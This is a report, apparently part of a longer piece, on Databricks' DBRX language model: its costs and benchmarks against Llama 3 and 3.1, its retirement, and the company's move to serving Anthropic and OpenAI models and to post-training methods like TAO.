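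### Running costs

Llama 3 70B needed about half as much memory as DBRX. At two bytes per parameter, it took up 140 gigabytes to DBRX's 264, so it could fit on two H100 chips instead of four, though with little room to spare.

DBRX needed about half as much computation per token as Llama 3 70B, because it uses 36 billion parameters at a time and Llama 3 70B uses all 70 billion. Databricks had measured DBRX generating text up to twice as fast as Llama 2 70B on the same hardware, and Llama 3 70B is about the same size as Llama 2 70B. Llama 3 also tended to write longer answers, averaging 583 tokens on Arena-Hard compared with DBRX's 415, so its average answer took about 2.7 times as much computation as DBRX's.

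DBRX was therefore probably cheaper to run for a company with enough users to keep four H100s busy. A company with few users would pay mainly for chips to hold the model in memory, so it would do better with Llama 3 70B.

DBRX could also accept 32,000 tokens of input, four times as many as Llama 3, which mattered to companies working with long documents. But in Databricks' own tests, its accuracy more than halved as inputs grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and fell to 19.9 percent at 32,000.

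Llama 3's 8B model needs less memory and computation than DBRX. It takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one chip, and uses less than a quarter of DBRX's computation per token. That left little reason to run DBRX for a simple chatbot.

### Whether Llama 3's style explains its ranking

Chatbot Arena voters ranked Llama 3 70B about level with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, although it scored lower than both on Arena-Hard. In May 2024, LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3* analyzed votes between Llama 3 and five leading commercial models to find out why.

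Llama 3's win rate depended heavily on the kind of prompt. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo rate the difficulty of prompts from 1,000 of these contests, using the seven criteria it had used to build Arena-Hard. Llama 3's win rate fell from about 50 percent on the easiest prompts to about 40 percent on the hardest. It did best at creative writing and brainstorming, and worst at tasks such as mathematics and translation. Removing duplicate prompts or giving each voter equal weight barely changed the win rate.

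LMSYS also found that Llama 3 used more exclamation marks than its opponents and that GPT-3.5 rated its answers as friendlier and more conversational. These traits were slightly more common in the contests it won, so its style may have helped, but the correlation does not show that style caused the wins.

None of this restores DBRX's lead over Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 was losing on hard prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all much stronger models than DBRX. On Arena-Hard, which consists of hard prompts, Llama 3 70B scored 41.1 and DBRX scored 23.9. The GPT-4 judge may have favored longer answers, but length cannot account for a gap that size, since Llama 2 70B Chat wrote even longer answers and scored 11.6. Friendliness does not raise scores on MMLU or GSM8K.

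The LMSYS analysis is more relevant to the 8B model. DBRX beat it by 3 points on Arena-Hard, with a narrow gap between their confidence intervals, but human voters preferred the 8B model. This reversal would make sense if the 8B model shared the 70B model's style and its weakness on hard prompts, but LMSYS studied only the 70B model. DBRX was probably still a better choice than the 8B model for difficult technical requests.

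### Llama 3.1

Llama 3 70B soon lost its lead too. By 16 July, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard file in connorchenn's *Upload leaderboard_table_20240629.csv* (2024) listed Google's open-weight Gemma 2, with only 27 billion parameters, at 57.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 46.6 for Llama 3 70B and 24.6 for DBRX.

On 23 July, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 15 times the compute used to train DBRX. The model scored 87.3 percent on MMLU, 89.0 on HumanEval and 96.8 on GSM8K. Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, judged it competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading commercial models at the time.

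Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and it had the hardware for the extra computation. Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, reported that Meta expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, more than 100 times as many as Databricks had used for DBRX. Lambert had estimated that DBRX cost $10 million to $30 million and wondered whether anyone, perhaps Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, would spend $1 billion on an open model.

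The 405B model was too large for many companies to run, since its parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The smaller Llama 3.1 models were a bigger threat to DBRX. They accepted up to 128,000 tokens of input, four times DBRX's limit. The new 8B model also scored 72.6 percent on HumanEval, which put it ahead of DBRX in programming as well as mathematics.

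## How Databricks turned from training base models to serving other companies' models

Databricks ended its launch post by calling the release "just the beginning of our work on DBRX" and telling readers to "expect much more to come". Llama 3 was already expected when Naveen Rao, a MosaicML co-founder who led generative AI at Databricks, told Analytics India Magazine that on quality, cost and speed together, "I don't think anyone's going to beat us in a long time".

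Databricks does not appear to have released another general-purpose base model after DBRX, though it may have planned one. In June 2024, two months after Llama 3 came out, Databricks' chief AI scientist, Jonathan Frankle, mentioned on Latent Space's podcast *State of the Art* that DBRX now had a toy dinosaur as its mascot. He then said he probably shouldn't talk about "Velociraptor", which might be a subject for later in the summer. The host took this as a hint about a name, but Databricks does not seem to have released anything called Velociraptor.

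Databricks was still training other kinds of models at that point. It had just released an image generator that it had spent a year building with the stock-photo company Shutterstock and had trained only on Shutterstock's pictures.

### DBRX's retirement

Databricks runs a hosted service that charges customers for each token a model processes. Its *Generative AI models maintenance policy* lists when the company withdrew each older model and which replacement it recommended. Databricks removed Llama 3 70B from the service on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. It served the 70B version of Llama 3.1 until Llama 3.3 replaced it on 11 December.

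Databricks withdrew the two MPT models in August 2024 and DBRX Instruct on 30 April 2025, 13 months after its launch. It told DBRX's users to move to Llama 3.3 70B. On the same day it stopped letting customers fine-tune DBRX (train it further on their own data) and recommended Llama 3.1 70B instead. Customers could still run DBRX by paying for reserved computing capacity.

Databricks' policy is to give three months' notice, so it had probably decided to retire DBRX by the end of January 2025. It also removed Mixtral from the service on the same day as DBRX and recommended the same replacement. Databricks had removed Llama 3 70B nine months earlier to make way for a newer Llama, but it had no newer DBRX to offer.

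### What DBRX cost

At launch, SiliconANGLE reported that DBRX had cost $10 million to train. But in a June 2026 interview, Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, chief executive Ali Ghodsi said Databricks had spent about $20 million on the computing cluster, of which only $4 million went on the run that produced DBRX.

Both of Ghodsi's figures are plausible. Suppose an H100 chip cost $2 to $3 an hour to rent and ran at 40 percent of its peak speed:

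- **Final run:** 2.6 × 10^24 operations, at 4 × 10^14 a second per chip, take about 1.8 million chip-hours. That costs $3.6 million to $5.4 million.
- **Whole cluster:** 3,072 chips for three months come to about 6.6 million chip-hours. That costs $13 million to $20 million.

Ghodsi's $4 million works out to about $2.20 per chip-hour. At that price, $20 million would rent the cluster for four months. Databricks had described the three months of main work as continuing months of earlier research, so an extra month of rental is plausible. The original $10 million, which was too high for the final run and too low for the whole project, would cover two months. That may be where the figure came from, but Databricks has not explained it.

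The other $16 million went to idle time, smaller runs and mistakes. Ghodsi told Newcomer that a cluster is never busy all the time, and that nobody sensible starts a full run without doing smaller ones first. Newcomer attributed much of the spending to inexperience. Some of it surely was due to that, but Databricks also used the small runs to choose its training data and design, so they were part of the cost of making DBRX.

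Hardware faults waste time on any large cluster. Frankle described on Latent Space how a chip that keeps correcting its own memory errors can slow down enough to hold up the whole job. Thieves had also twice stolen his team's network cables before delivery to the data centre.

Ghodsi's $20 million is in the middle of Lambert's launch-day estimate of $10 million to $30 million, but Lambert had engineers and data contracts in mind as well as the cluster. In Interconnects he warned that such estimates are "artificially deflated" because they leave out earlier models and projects. He thought a team starting from nothing should expect to pay at least double.

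### What Databricks got for the money

The cluster cost about 1.5 percent of what Databricks had paid for MosaicML, so DBRX did not need to achieve much to be worthwhile. Databricks wanted it partly as proof that its tools worked. Frankle told MIT EECS that DBRX mattered because Databricks had built it with tools its customers could use too. In Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*, he argued that researchers do not accept bold claims without evidence they can examine, and that releasing a model is often the most direct way to provide it. Releasing DBRX provided some of that evidence because outsiders could test the model, but they could not examine its training data.

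Databricks also gained experience, and after DBRX its staff included people who had built a top model from scratch. Frankle said on Latent Space that what the company sells is largely the result of having "gone through this suffering" with large clusters and turned the lessons into a product. In a later conversation, UXM's *Nuclear Fusion, No Power Lines*, he said that to lead such a model's development he would probably hire someone who had done it before, to avoid relearning "every lesson the hard way".

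DBRX's effect on sales is harder to judge because Databricks has not published how many customers the model brought in or how many of them later trained a model of the same class.

That second group was probably small. Frankle advised most companies against starting with their own model in *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures* (2024), an episode of Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint. According to a machine-written summary of the episode on TubeGraph, he suggested first spending as little as 20 cents on prompting an existing model to see whether AI suited the task. A company could then supply the model with its own documents, and later fine-tune it if it was used enough to justify the expense. He thought training from scratch made sense in special cases, such as protein models, languages with little available text,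 or code completion that has to be very fast and cheap.

DBRX showed that Databricks could train a base model, an ability few of its customers needed. Databricks probably benefited more from the experience of training it than from showing that it could, because running large clusters reliably is also useful for improving existing models.

### Why Databricks stopped

Databricks never announced that it was giving up on base models, so its reasons have to be pieced together from scattered interviews. Frankle gave the most direct explanation on the Redpoint podcast, published on 12 November 2024. According to TubeGraph's machine-written summary, which may not quote him exactly, he called the world of open models "exceedingly well covered" because of the huge investments of companies like Meta and the work of the Allen Institute for AI. He said Databricks would concentrate on gaps others had left,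 such as helping customers test their AI systems, choose between fine-tuning and retrieval, work with incomplete data, and connect models into larger systems.

Frankle similarly told UXM that AI developers had built something like nuclear fusion but had forgotten the power lines and the household appliances. He thought people would keep finding new uses for existing models even if progress in models stopped for five to ten years.

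Databricks' chief revenue officer, Ron Gabrisko, has made a more commercial argument. In a 2026 interview, summarised by the Chinese journalist 许 in *10年，1百万美元到70亿美元ARR！“当红炸子鸡”Databrick讲述“企业级AI的核心护城河*, he said that no single model gives a company a lasting advantage. He argued that models are becoming more alike, and that the quality of an answer depends on whether the model can reach a company's own data and interpret it correctly. Customers may change model suppliers, but their data and access rules stay where they are. This view is convenient for a company that sells data software, but it is also consistent with what happened to DBRX, which lost its place to other models within weeks.

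Nobody at Databricks appears to have publicly named Llama 3 as the reason for the change. Frankle came closest when he mentioned Meta's spending, which would have been expensive to match. Llama 3.1 405B, which Databricks' customers could already download for free, took almost 15 times as much computation as DBRX. At the price Databricks paid for computation, the final training run alone would have cost about $58 million. If experiments and idle time had added the same proportion as they did for DBRX, the total would have been close to $300 million.

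The timing also suggests that Llama 3 was not the only cause. Frankle was still hinting at something new in June 2024. Meta then released Llama 3.1, and by November Frankle was saying that others had the field covered. Llama 3 had taken DBRX's place among open models, but the prospect of having to keep up with each new Meta release was probably what made a successor unattractive. This is an inference from dates and costs, and Databricks has neither confirmed nor denied it.

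### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Meta's models were free to download, but many customers also wanted the strongest commercial ones. On 26 March 2025, Databricks (2025) announced a five-year partnership to offer Anthropic's Claude models directly on its platform to more than 10,000 customers. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks partners with Anthropic and touts breakthrough in reinforcement learning* (2025) reported that the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would be available on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Tech Newsday's *Data Intelligence Firm Databricks and Anthropic enter 5 year partnership* (2025) noted that Databricks had once made news with its own model.

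The agreement came one day short of a year after Databricks launched DBRX as an alternative to closed models, and Databricks now sold access to some of those models. It could still argue that customers were better off than before, because they could use Claude alongside open models without moving their data.

A similar agreement with OpenAI followed on 25 September 2025. Databricks (2025) described it as a "$100 million partnership" to bring OpenAI's models to more than 20,000 customers. *Databricks Will Pay $100 Million to Add OpenAI Models* (Rowe, 2025) reported that Databricks would pay the $100 million, while *Databricks, OpenAI team up with $100M deal to simplify enterprise AI deployment* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that the partnership should generate more than $100 million in revenue. Both could be true if Databricks pays OpenAI for the models and charges its customers for using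 them. Databricks said the deal would not affect its relationship with Anthropic.

On 28 October 2025, Databricks made OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally available and added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, according to its release notes (*October 2025*, 2025).

Constellation Research's *Databricks forges partnership with Anthropic* described a wider move by data platforms to add leading models, and gave Snowflake, the maker of Arctic, as another example.

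### Training on top of existing models

Databricks kept its research team and moved it to post-training. Alongside the Anthropic agreement, it publicised Test-time Adaptive Optimization (TAO), a method for improving an existing open model at a particular task.

Fine-tuning normally requires labelled data, meaning example requests paired with good answers. Companies often have plenty of requests but few good answers, and paying experts to write them is slow. TAO needs only the requests. The model writes several possible answers to each one, a scoring system rates them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce highly rated answers more often. All the extra computation happens during training, so the improved model costs no more to run than the original.

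Frankle discussed the method in Eye on AI's *#261 Jonathan Frankle*, which presented it as a way to beat traditional fine-tuning without labelled data. The weak point is the scoring system, because if it gives wrong answers higher scores, the model learns to produce more of them.

TAO suited Databricks' new position better than DBRX had, because the company could start with the best open model available and switch when a better one came out. Meta's investment in Llama, which had made DBRX hard to justify, made methods like TAO more valuable.

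By 2026, Databricks was also training custom models for its own products. At the company's June conference, Frankle told Hiner that the best way to give those products fast and cheap models was "to train our own stuff" (*Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in*). He said customers could use the same technology, and could choose between open, closed and custom models once they had settled on a use. He called himself a "reinforcement learning guy" and did not describe a return to large base models.

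The main product is Genie, an assistant that answers questions about a company's data by writing and running database queries. Frankle tests Databricks' internal version on questions whose answers he knows. Before meeting a customer, he sends the same questionnaire to Genie and to the salesperson responsible, then asks the salesperson to mark Genie's answers. Frankle said Genie did very well but was "far from perfect". In the interview that 许 summarised, Gabrisko said he used Genie to forecast Databricks' revenue, with an error of about 1 to 2 percent.

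Both reports are the company's own accounts of its product, and neither includes a comparison with another system. They also do not separate the contribution of Databricks' custom models from that of the commercial models available on its platform.

### Databricks in late 2026

Customers now reach most outside models through Unity Gateway, a Databricks product that also tracks spending and controls access. OpenAI has described customers using GPT-5.5 through Unity Gateway to direct groups of more specialised AI agents. In August 2026, Databricks added a feature that picks a model for each coding task.

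Databricks publishes an index of the gateway's traffic, based on anonymised data from thousands of companies. In the 2 November 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI are the only closed-model developers with their own categories. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok share a third category.

The only developers of open-weight models with their own categories in the index are Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all of them Chinese. Databricks still counts Zhipu's GLM-5.2 separately, although Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3, which suggests that customers still use the older model. Llama, the recommended replacement for DBRX in 2025, now falls under "other". The index does not name DBRX.

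Databricks has grown quickly without a leading model of its own. In June, Ghodsi announced that revenue was running at $6.9 billion a year, more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*千亿美元估值AI独角兽营收创新高！ARR暴涨80%，AI产品年入115亿*, 2026). AI products accounted for $1.7 billion of that, up from $1.4 billion in February. In August, Databricks raised $5 billion at a valuation of $190 billion (Stanciuc, *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*, 2026).

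AI products made up about a quarter of revenue. Their revenue rose by 21 percent between the two announcements, while the company's total rose by 28 percent, from $5.4 billion. The comparison may understate AI's effect on growth, since agents also make heavy use of Databricks' ordinary data services.

Ghodsi said in June that agents were raising computing costs as well as revenue, and that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, would fall. He told the conference that AI use was "going to get extremely expensive" (Albertson, 2026, *Key takeaways from day two of the Databricks Data + AI Summit*).

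Databricks also competes with at least one of its suppliers. In November it introduced a Genie tool that runs in the background and follows an employee's working day. Oreskovic (2026), in *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign of the AI industry's*, noted that the launch came shortly after Anthropic renewed its push for corporate users.
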